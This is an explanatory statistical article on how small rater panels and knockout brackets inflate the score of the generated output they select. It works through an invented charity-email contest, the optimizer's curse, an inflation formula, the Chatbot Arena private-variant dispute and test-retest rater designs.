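# Overfitting to small rater panels when generated outputs are selected by tournament

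## What a panel contest measures and why its winner looks too good

People who use generative models often have a model write many versions of something and then ask a few people which is best. In this kind of panel contest, the versions are the candidates, the people are the panel, and the organiser keeps the candidate the panel likes most. The winner's average score or share of the votes tends to be too high, even when the raters are honest and careful, because the winner is usually a candidate whose scores happened to come out high with those particular people on that day. This is overfitting, which means mistaking the accidents of a small sample, here the panel, for a general pattern.

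### A contest from start to finish

Suppose a charity wants one paragraph for a fundraising email, and a language model writes 16 candidates. Three people each score all 16 from 0 to 100. The organiser averages each paragraph's three scores to get its panel score, then keeps only the paragraph with the highest panel score. Researchers call this best-of-n selection (n is 16 here). *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes the usual automated form, in which a system samples several answers to one prompt, scores them and picks one.

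The three people could instead vote on pairs of paragraphs in a knockout bracket, where the loser of each comparison drops out. Sixteen paragraphs need 15 matches (8 + 4 + 2 + 1) and therefore 45 votes, close to the 48 scores needed for best-of-n. The votes give less information, though, because half the paragraphs leave after a single match. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a bracket, with AI judges voting, to choose among a model's solutions to a problem. The paper reports that a strong candidate can go out early if it draws a hard opponent, but that this was rarely a concern in practice. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) sets the knockout beside another option, comparing every pair, which would take 120 matches for sixteen paragraphs.

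Organisers choose prompts and model versions in the same way. For *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), nine raters compared short excerpts from twelve text generators and from real text. They produced 300 usable judgments, on average fewer than four for each of the 78 possible pairs of sources. Panels also produce training data. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries and used them to train a reward model, which predicts the output people would prefer.

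### What goes into a rating

What the charity wants to know is each paragraph's true quality: the average score it would get from the whole population it is meant for, in this case everyone on the mailing list. Nobody observes that number. A single rating from a single person is a mixture:

$$\text{rating} = \text{true quality} + \text{severity} + \text{rater taste} + \text{momentary noise}$$

Severity, a rater's general habit of scoring low or high, can differ widely between raters. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the output of the same eight systems, and their average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. The annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had averages from 2.30 to 3.65, and some gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 in 10% of cases, others in up to 81%. Yet severity is the least harmful part of the mixture. Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision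 System Engineering* that a judge who raises every score by the same amount cannot change the winner, provided the same judges score everything. If the charity's three people instead split the pile and each read about five paragraphs, the lenient reader's five would have an advantage.

Rater taste is a person's stable liking for a particular candidate, beyond what the average person feels. For example, one reader might like a paragraph about a dog more than most readers do, and still like it more a week later. To separate taste from chance, a researcher has to ask the same person twice, which few studies do. Lavan and Sutherland (2024) did this in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*. About thirty people rated 84 recorded voices for each trait, and everyone rated every voice twice. For age, gender and health, agreement between listeners explained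 more of the variation than personal taste did. For trustworthiness, friendliness, competence, dominance and attractiveness, taste explained about as much as agreement. Judging whether a paragraph is moving seems closer to judging whether a voice is trustworthy than whether it is old, although the exact proportions may differ for prose.

Raters' tastes can vary enough to hide the differences between systems that a contest is meant to find. The three raters in *Two Emojis of Difference* disagreed so much about which systems were good that their scores could not identify a winner. A test that treated those three people as the only raters who mattered found clear differences between the systems (p < 10⁻¹⁶), but a test that treated them as a sample from a larger population did not (p = 0.76).

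Momentary noise is the part of a rating that would change if the same person judged the same candidate again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared AI responses and repeated the comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They took the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better, which is not far above chance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one annotator gave an identical chatbot answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, though this example came from a deliberate search for inconsistencies.

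The formula assumes that the raters are a fair sample of the audience, but often they are not. If all three of the charity's raters work in its office, they may all like paragraphs that explain how the charity is run, while the people on the mailing list may not. This is pool bias, a preference that everyone in the recruiting pool shares and the intended audience does not. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which hired labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their own labelers closely, and these labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The training brought the labelers' judgments close to the researchers', but it could not show that ordinary readers of the summaries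 share the researchers' taste.

Adding raters from the same pool helps little. Individual taste and noise average out as a panel grows, but the biases raters share do not. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. A fresh panel of raters who took no part in choosing the winner would repeat the mistake if it came from the same office, and the agreement between the two panels would look like confirmation.

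Even a perfect measurement of true quality would not show whether a fundraising email raises money, because the whole mailing list might score a paragraph highly and give nothing. Generalizability theory is the branch of statistics that studies how far a score would hold under other raters or conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the theory, explains that a score may generalize well over conditions, but that showing it reflects what one meant to measure takes additional evidence. For a fundraising email, that evidence is donations.

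### How fair ratings produce an inflated winner

In the invented example below, three separate panels score the same four paragraphs. Bold type marks each panel's winner.

| Candidate | True quality | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Average of the panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | **67** | 55 | 60 |
| B | 54 | **65** | 50 | 47 | 54 |
| C | 54 | 52 | 50 | **60** | 54 |
| D | 50 | 47 | 45 | 58 | 50 |
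| Winner's score minus its true quality | | 11 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Along each row, some panels overrate the paragraph and others underrate it, but the scores average out to exactly its true quality, so the ratings are unbiased. A contest organiser, however, has only one column and picks the highest number in it. Panel 1 happened to overrate B by 11 points, which is why B won there. When other panels underrated B, it lost, so its low scores are not among the winning scores. The winners have an average panel score of 64 and an average true quality of 56. The difference of 8 points is the inflation, which is the winner's panel score minus its true quality, averaged over many contests.

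A bracket has the same problem, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose all 16 paragraphs are equally good and every vote is a coin toss, so each paragraph's true vote share is 50%. One of them still has to win four matches in a row, with at least two of the three votes in each. The champion therefore gets at least two thirds of the votes in its matches, and 75% on average, which looks like a strong result even though the paragraph is no better than the other fifteen.

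The effect also occurs without human raters. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied public leaderboards of language models, where the small sample is a set of test tasks. Each model's score is unbiased on its own, but sorting the scores biases the top one upward. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top score was too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. The estimate was 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks are a much larger sample than a panel of three raters. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

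### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

A winning output tends to score lower when raters judge it again, because an unusually high score usually reflects some luck that doesn't carry over. The oldest name for this effect is regression to the mean.

Economists know the effect from auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells how three Atlantic Richfield engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, explained in 1971 why oil companies were earning so little on the drilling rights they had won in the Gulf of Mexico. Suppose each company's experts estimate the value of a tract, and their estimates are right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to be the company that overestimated the most. Estimates varied widely. At a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

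In an experiment that Thaler also describes, Bazerman and Samuelson later got the same result with business students bidding on jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions. So winners can be too optimistic even when the group's average guess is too low.

Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. In the harsher form, the winner pays more than the prize is worth and loses money. In the milder form, the prize is worth less than the winner estimated, but the deal may still be profitable. The organiser of a panel contest faces the milder form, which can occur without an auction. Harrison and March (1984) called it postdecision surprise and showed that it follows any decision with many alternatives or great uncertainty. In Thaler's example, a university department that interviews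 more candidates for a professorship hires a better person, but that person is more likely to fall short of expectations.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name in decision analysis. In the paper's simplest case, three options have the same true value, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. This overestimate grows with the number of options and shrinks when their true values differ.

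Even a single candidate will tend to look too good if the organiser keeps it only when it seems to beat the present version. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which is about AI systems that repeatedly adopt the best-measured of several changes, gives an example. In it, a change does harm of size *e*, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of *e*. The measurement is usually negative, and the system rejects the change. When the measurement is positive, the error averages about 1.53*e*, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about 0.5*e* on average.

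### A poor choice and an overstated one

A panel can choose well and still overrate its winner. In the table above, Panel 2 picked A, which is the best of the four, but overstated it by 7 points. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) describes the curse as an overly optimistic estimate of the chosen option, not a bad decision.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) express this as an identity. They call the loss from not picking the best option regret. Panels 1 and 3 each chose a paragraph with a true quality of 54 when one of 60 was available, and Panel 2 lost nothing, so the average regret is 4 points. The winners' average score of 64 is also 4 points above the best paragraph's true quality of 60, and the two amounts add up to the 8 points of inflation. The same inflation could arise without regret if every panel picked A and scored it at 68.

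How far the two can come apart is visible in figures that Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published for three options. When the true values lie one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the winner's estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. At two standard deviations the choice is right 92% of the time and the overstatement is 0.21. (The 2006 paper printed much smaller overstatements, 0.22 and 0.05, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

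A contest can also choose poorly without overstating its winner's quality, which makes the mistake harder to notice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge that ties all four at the top. The pick is then random and has an expected quality of 0.74, so most of the best answer's advantage over the others is lost.

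Which failure matters depends on what the organiser does next. A charity that only needs a paragraph to send out should care about regret. If it wants to announce that readers give the new email 65 out of 100, or to decide whether the new paragraph improves on the old one enough to replace it, it needs the winner's true quality, and the panel score is the wrong number to use. Correcting that score doesn't necessarily change which option to choose. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, choosing the option with the highest average was the best way to limit regret whenever the options really differed, even when that average was a poor estimate of the chosen option's true quality.

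## Calculating how much the winner's score is inflated

Before collecting any ratings, an organiser can calculate the expected inflation from rough values for four quantities: the number of candidates, the number of raters, how much the candidates truly differ in quality, and how much ratings vary for other reasons. The calculation below assumes that the same *k* raters score all *n* candidates, that true quality and rating errors are normally distributed, and that the errors are independent of each other and of quality.

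### The formula

Let *Vq* be the variance of true quality among the candidates and *Ve* the variance of the error in one rating. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) Error here covers both rater taste and momentary noise. Severity drops out, because the same raters score every candidate. Averaging *k* ratings divides the error variance by *k*, so the variance of the panel scores is

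$$S^2 = V_q + \frac{V_e}{k}$$

The reliability of the panel scores is the share of this variance that comes from true quality:

$$r = \frac{V_q}{S^2}$$

The next ingredient is the winner's measured lead, meaning how far its panel score lies above the average candidate's. The highest of *n* draws from a normal distribution lies a certain number of standard deviations above the mean, on average, and that number depends only on *n*. Call it κ(*n*), the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral, which for the maximum becomes

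$$\kappa(n) = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw falls below *x*. The integral covers the case in which one particular candidate lands at *x* and the other *n* − 1 land below it. The factor *n* is needed because any candidate could come first. The integral is easy to compute numerically, and for 16 candidates it comes to 1.77. The measured lead is therefore *S* × κ(*n*).

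Only part of that lead is real. When a candidate scores one point above the average, the expected share of the point that comes from quality is *r*, and the other 1 − *r* comes from error. This holds for the winner too, because the organiser chose it by its panel score and nothing else. So:

$$\text{true lead} = r\,S\,\kappa(n)$$

$$\text{inflation} = (1-r)\,S\,\kappa(n) = \kappa(n)\,\frac{V_e/k}{\sqrt{V_q+V_e/k}}$$

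Arbuzov gives an equivalent formula for the best of several items scored by one evaluator. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* derives the same split and identifies it with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. In that paper's experiments with rewritten prompts, the real share of the winner's lead differed from the formula's *r* by 0.064 on average.

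After a contest, an organiser can estimate both parts of the formula from the score sheet. *S* is the standard deviation of the *n* panel scores. To estimate *Ve*, the organiser takes each rating, subtracts that rater's average and that candidate's average, and adds back the overall average. The organiser then squares the results, adds up the squares and divides the total by (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1). With 16 candidates and three raters, the divisor is 30, so the estimate is usable but rough.

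### Three raters and twelve

As an invented example, suppose that *Vq* = 0.25 and *Ve* = 0.75 in the charity's contest. Severity aside, a single rating then has a variance of 1, a quarter of which reflects real differences between paragraphs. Suppose also that one unit equals 20 points on the charity's scale from 0 to 100, and that the average paragraph scores 50.

With three raters, the error variance of a panel score is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25, the same as the quality variance. So *S*² = 0.5, *S* = 0.71 and *r* = 0.5. The winner's measured lead is 0.71 × 1.77 = 1.25, or 25 points. Since *r* = 0.5, half of that lead, 0.62, reflects true quality. On average the charity sees a winning score of 75 for a paragraph whose true quality is about 62.

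With twelve raters, the error variance falls to 0.0625, which makes *S* = 0.56 and *r* = 0.8. The measured lead is 0.99 and the true lead is 0.79. The charity sees a winning score of 70 for a paragraph whose true quality is 66. The larger panel gives a lower winning score but selects a better paragraph, so an organiser who compared the two contests by their winning scores would wrongly prefer the smaller panel.

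| Candidates | Raters | Ratings needed | Reliability | Measured lead | True lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.25 | 1.77 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 3 | 48 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 12 | 192 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 3 | 192 | 0.50 | 1.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 12 | 768 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.26 |

Two of these contests use 192 ratings each. Their winners are almost equally good (true leads of 0.79 and 0.83), but the contest with 64 candidates and three raters inflates its winner's score four times as much as the other.

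All these figures are averages over many contests, and a single winner's score can be inflated by more or less. Given its panel score, a winner's true quality has a standard deviation of √(*Vq*(1 − *r*)). That is 0.35 with three raters (7 points on the charity's scale) and 0.22 with twelve (between 4 and 5 points).

An organiser who doesn't know how much the candidates differ can still calculate an upper limit on the inflation by assuming that they are all equally good. *Vq* is then zero, the whole measured lead is luck, and the inflation is κ(*n*) × √(*Ve*/*k*). For 16 candidates, that is 0.88 with three raters and 0.44 with twelve. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves, for a related model of accumulating scores, that real differences between the options can only reduce the selection bias.

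The formula leaves out pool bias, which doesn't shrink as *k* grows, so it underestimates the inflation for large panels drawn from one narrow group. Arbuzov works through a contest among 20 equally good language models, scored on a log-odds scale. One judge overstates the winner's score by 2.09. Ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce this to 0.66, but if their tastes correlate at 0.9, it falls only to 1.07, and adding more such judges could never bring it below 0.89.

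### Why inflation grows slowly with more candidates

Quadrupling the number of candidates from 16 to 64 raises the inflation by only a third, because the number of candidates enters the formula only through κ(*n*):

| Candidates | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ(*n*) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.34 |

A new candidate changes the result only if it beats every earlier one. The second candidate has a 1 in 2 chance of doing so, the seventeenth 1 in 17, and the sixty-fifth 1 in 65. Late winners usually win narrowly, because very high scores are rare in a normal distribution. The first 16 candidates therefore raise κ from 0 to 1.77, and the next 48 add only 0.58.

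Many papers use the approximation √(2 ln *n*) instead of κ(*n*). *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* warns that it holds only for large *n*. For four candidates it gives 1.67, when the correct value is 1.03, and for 16 candidates it gives 2.35, which is still a third too high.

Adding candidates also raises the winner's true lead, in the same proportion as the inflation, because the reliability stays the same. With three raters, going from 16 to 64 paragraphs improves the winner's true quality by 0.2 and inflates its score by a further 0.2. A long list of candidates therefore doesn't harm the choice, but it does make the winning score less believable.

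### Exceptional candidates and near-copies

The assumption that quality is normally distributed matters most at the top of the ranking. Consider three pools of 16 paragraphs, each with a quality variance of 0.25. If quality is normally distributed, the inflation with three raters is 0.62, as above. If fifteen paragraphs are equally good and the sixteenth is 2.07 units better, the sixteenth wins about 98% of the time, and the inflation is only about 0.04 because it rarely needs lucky ratings to win. Halving its measured lead, as a reliability of 0.5 suggests, would greatly underestimate its quality. If the sixteenth is instead 2.07 units worse, the winner comes from the fifteen equals and the inflation is 0.87. A garbled or off-topic candidate makes the panel look more reliable than it is at telling the good ones apart, so an organiser should set such candidates aside before estimating the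 variances.

Simulations by Berman and colleagues show the same pattern. The inflation was largest with small samples and near-ties, and it was usually too small to need correcting when one option was clearly better. The advantage has to be fairly large, though. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, spacing the three options' true values 0.4 standard errors apart lowers the overstatement only from 0.85 to 0.78, while spacing them three standard errors apart lowers it to 0.07.

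Near-copies are common when one model writes all the candidates from one prompt. Suppose the sixteen paragraphs are rewordings of each other, so that their quality variance is only a quarter as large, 0.0625. The inflation then depends on whether each rater's errors are also similar across the versions. If the errors vary as much as before, three raters give the winner a measured lead of 0.99, the same as twelve raters did in the original contest, but 0.79 of that lead is now inflation, whereas 0.79 of the original lead was real. If the error variance between the versions also falls to a quarter, every lead in the three-rater example halves, and the inflation is 0.31. Errors of taste are often shared between copies, since someone who loves dogs will probably like every version of the dog paragraph, but a lapse of attention affects only the version the rater is reading at the time.

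The similarity between two candidates is a poor guide to how similarly they will score. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined fine-tuned versions of one small language model on a large general exam and a much smaller set of mathematics problems. The versions' right and wrong answers correlated at 0.90 across all the questions pooled, but their overall scores correlated at only 0.46. The overall score gave both tests equal weight, so the small mathematics test caused about 91% of the score's chance variation. Treating the exam's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample raised the correlation between scores to 0.92. Similarly, two paragraphs may share nine tenths of their words and still get quite different scores if readers react mainly to the opening line.

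Yang and Chen also calculated how much such resemblance reduces the effect of selection. In their scenarios, to count as statistically better than a rival, the best of 27 related variants must lead by the same margin as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, with the lower number applying when the variants' scores are most alike. Since outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried or how alike they were, Yang and Chen recommend stating how many hidden attempts can be assumed before a published lead loses statistical support. One third-place claim on a public leaderboard lost that support once they assumed three attempts.

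### Chatbot Arena and the 27 variants

The best-known dispute over this kind of inflation in human votes concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a request and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed language models. The site converts the votes into an Arena Score, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let developers test several private variants of a model and publish only the one they preferred. To count the variants, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had developed it. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

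Singh and colleagues simulated this practice to estimate how much it raises a score, but they report two incompatible results. The main text gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and the appendix gives 50 points from 20. The two results cannot describe the same pool, since 20 variants cannot gain less on average than 10. The first requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. In a nearby example, the appendix assumes a standard deviation of 20 points and uses the approximation √(2 ln *n*), which together give a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. The smaller figure therefore fits the appendix's calculations, but neither figure is a measurement, because the researchers assumed the spread of the scores.

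Most of the simulated gain is also real. The simulation draws *true* scores and keeps the highest, so its winner is better than the average variant. The appendix adds voting noise but labels the winner's whole lead "bias". The formula separates the real part of the lead from the inflation. In the appendix, the noise in a score is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. With a true spread of 20 points, the reliability is 0.91, and the best of 20 variants has a measured lead of 39 points, of which about 36 are real and fewer than 4 are inflation. Inflation is greatest when all the variants are equally good. The winner of 27 such variants would score about 13 points too high after 3,000 votes each, which corresponds to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%.

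Singh and colleagues also tested the effect in March 2025 by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the site twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the error margins of the identical copies overlap. It gave the scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of about 20. If these are 95% margins, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a third of the time, so the gap is ordinary luck. This doesn't rebut the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores benefits from that luck, and the overlap shows how large the benefit can be. The 38-point gap between the two different variants combines luck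 with a possible difference in quality, and a single comparison cannot separate them.

Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, again using the rough approximation. Using the exact κ(50) of 2.25 reduces this to 14.3. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone therefore differ by only a few points. They disagree more about access. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew of the option, while Arena pointed out that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone.

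Arena also argued that the bias soon disappears, because new visitors keep voting after a model's release. But if the winner was chosen using 3,000 votes and 2,000 fresh ones are added to the same average, three fifths of the inflation remains. The inflation disappears completely only if the score excludes the old votes. In its reply, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only where a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

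The later rules are broader in one respect. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, treats the score of any model tested anonymously before its release as preliminary until the model has collected "enough fresh votes", a number the policy doesn't specify. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on how many variants can be tested at a time, such as three, but Arena adopted neither. The newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps the same rules. A private variant needs at least 1,000 votes before its developer sees a result. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would look about 22 points better than it is.

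Arena also tightened its rules on which model a score belongs to. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters. A developer that offers a model on the site before its public release must now confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested.

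## Separating the panel's own taste from chance

The inflation formula combines rater taste and momentary noise into a single error variance because both raise the winner's score in the same way. The difference matters when the organiser checks the result. If the charity's three raters score the winning paragraph again a week later, their moods and lapses of attention will have changed, but the rater who loves dogs will still have that preference, so the same panel can confirm a choice that other readers would not share.

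### Rating every candidate twice

Separating taste from noise requires every rater to score every candidate twice. An analysis based on generalizability theory can then estimate how much of the variance comes from each source, such as the rater or the occasion.

Two ratings of a paragraph by the same person both reflect its quality and that person's taste, whereas ratings by different people have only the quality in common. Suppose the error variance of 0.75 in the charity's contest consists of taste variance *Vt* = 0.35 and noise variance *Vn* = 0.40. Adding the quality variance of 0.25 gives a total of 1, so each rater's first and second scores correlate at 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60, while the scores of two different raters correlate at only 0.25. An organiser who observes these two correlations can infer that quality accounts for 0.25 of the variance, taste for 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, and noise for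 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

The organiser can also calculate the variances directly from the score sheets. To estimate the noise variance, *Vn*, the organiser subtracts each second rating from the first, subtracts that rater's average difference, squares the results, adds them up and divides by 2*k*(*n* − 1), which is 90 for the charity. To estimate the taste variance, *Vt*, the organiser averages each rater's two scores for a paragraph and applies the earlier procedure for *Ve* to these averages. The result estimates *Vt* + *Vn*/2, so subtracting half of *Vn* leaves *Vt*. With 16 paragraphs and three raters, the estimate of 0.35 would have a standard error of about 0.15, so it is only a rough guide.

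The two ratings should be some days apart. A rater who remembers the first score and repeats it makes the noise look too small and the taste too large. A bad mood has the same effect if the rater gives both scores while in it.

### The same panel and a fresh one

The winner's expected lead in a second round depends on who does the rating:

$$\text{same panel again} = \kappa(n)\,\frac{V_q + V_t/k}{S} \qquad\qquad \text{fresh panel} = \kappa(n)\,\frac{V_q}{S}$$

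As before, *S* is the standard deviation of the panel scores in the original contest. The noise appears in neither numerator because it changes from one occasion to the next. The panel's taste remains if the same people rate again, but averages to zero if the raters are new.

In the charity's contest, the winner's measured lead was 1.25. If the same three people rate the paragraphs again, the lead should fall to about 0.92. With a new panel, it should fall to 0.62, the true lead. On the scale from 0 to 100, these leads correspond to scores of 75, 68 and 62. The charity could truthfully report that its panel had rated the winner twice and that most of the lead remained, but about 6 of the 18 points still above 50 would reflect only what these three people happen to like.

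These are averages over many contests, and a single retest is much less precise. With three raters, the winner's second score has a standard deviation of about 10 points with the same panel and 12 with a fresh one. A score of 68 could easily come from either kind of retest.

The winner's lead over the other paragraphs is also easier to check than its score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the candidates, from absolute error, which also includes anything that raises or lowers all the scores. The raters' harshness doesn't affect the comparison when the same people rated all the paragraphs, but it does matter if the charity announces that readers give the email 62 out of 100. A new panel of harsh raters could give the winner a lower score and still confirm its whole lead, so the new raters need to score some of the losing paragraphs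 too.

The split between taste and noise also determines how best to use extra ratings. Suppose the charity can collect 96 ratings instead of 48. If its three raters score everything twice and the charity averages the results, the winner's true lead rises from 0.62 to 0.67. If six people score everything once, it rises to 0.72. Even a hundred ratings of each paragraph by the same three people would raise it only to 0.73, because repetition averages out the noise but not their taste. Adding raters averages out both, so it is the better way to choose a winner, though second ratings are useful for estimating the variances.

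### How large the taste share is

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the double-rating design with 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna. Each rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, then rated them all again a week later. The table gives the results for the women who rated by their own taste, leaving out rater severity and small differences between the sessions. The last two columns apply the formulas above to a contest with three raters.

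| What people judged | Shared judgment | Taste | Noise | Lead left with the same panel | Lead left with a fresh panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's paragraphs (invented) | 25% | 35% | 40% | 73% | 50% |
| Abstract paintings | 19% | 55% | 27% | 81% | 41% |
| Men's faces | 50% | 29% | 21% | 90% | 75% |

A same-panel retest is most misleading for the paintings. Each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71, but any two people's ratings correlated at only about 0.2. The winner of a painting contest judged by three people would keep four fifths of its lead if the same people rated the paintings again, but only two fifths if three new people did.

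The shared part in both rows is probably larger than in most contests among generated outputs. Leder and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that people in a preliminary study had liked to very different degrees. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* describes an earlier study of faces by Hönekopp, in which people shared only about half of the stable variation in their attractiveness ratings, and the proportion depended heavily on how varied the faces were. Sixteen paragraphs that one model writes from one prompt are likely to be less varied than a hundred paintings, so individual taste would probably account for more of the variation in their ratings.

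For generated text, researchers have mostly measured agreement between raters without asking any rater to score the same text twice. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed news summaries that 15 trained raters had scored from 1 to 7 for Stiennon and colleagues. Pairs of raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation, so the raters shared roughly half of the variation in overall quality. But the summaries came from 19 sources, ranging from models without training in the task to human writers, and raters would probably agree less about the much more similar output of one model. The charity's assumed 0.25 for such output is therefore plausible, though agreement alone doesn't show how much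 of the rest is taste and how much is noise.

Wine competitions can measure the noise directly, because an organiser can pour the same wine twice without the judge knowing. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each series of 30 wines included three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for those samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

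Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If readers of paragraphs behave the same way, ratings are noisiest for the candidates competing for first place, and an estimate based on the average noise variance will understate how much the winner's score is inflated. An organiser can check this by comparing how much repeat ratings vary for the best few candidates and for the worst.

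Consistency alone does not make a judge a good guide to other people's opinions. In *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, Ashton (2012) treats expertise as requiring judges both to score the same wine similarly on different occasions and to agree with each other. A judge with firm but unusual preferences meets only the first requirement, and a retest would not reveal that those preferences are unusual.

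### Severe raters and cautious raters

In the summary data, most of the rated summaries were rated by only one person, so differences in rater severity did not average out. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found three raters who were mostly severe and three who were consistently lenient. One of the severe raters also tended to use the middle of the scale. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates each summary's quality together with each rater's severity and use of the scale. In the unadjusted averages, the best language model was T5, which scored higher than every model trained on human feedback. After the adjustment, two of those models ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. This new ranking is less certain than it looks, because the researchers had to fit the Rasch model separately for each source, which makes scores harder to compare across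 sources.

When every rater scores every paragraph, differences in severity cancel out without any such model, but differences in how widely raters spread their scores remain. If one rater uses the whole range from 0 to 100 and the other two stay between 45 and 55, the first rater chooses the winner almost alone. *Wine stars and bars* mentions this problem in wine competitions, hundreds of which still rank wines by adding up the judges' ratings. The organiser can give raters equal influence by dividing each rater's scores by their standard deviation before averaging. But if a rater's scores are close together because the paragraphs seemed equally good, that rater then contributes mostly noise.

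### How many raters are enough

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) tested how researchers should divide a budget between more items and more raters per item. They built a simulator from real ratings of toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations and similar material, and varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and raters per item from 1 to 500. For each combination, they checked whether a comparison of two AI models would detect a real difference. The usual one, three or five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often took more than ten. Yet about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if divided well.

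Adding items was generally better than adding raters for checking whether a model matches the majority's verdict, but adding raters was better for capturing the range of opinion on each item. A contest among 16 paragraphs resembles the second case, since each paragraph is a single item and the organiser cannot make up for measuring it poorly by adding other paragraphs. A contest among prompts is different because each prompt can produce many outputs, and judging only one of them would add another source of chance.

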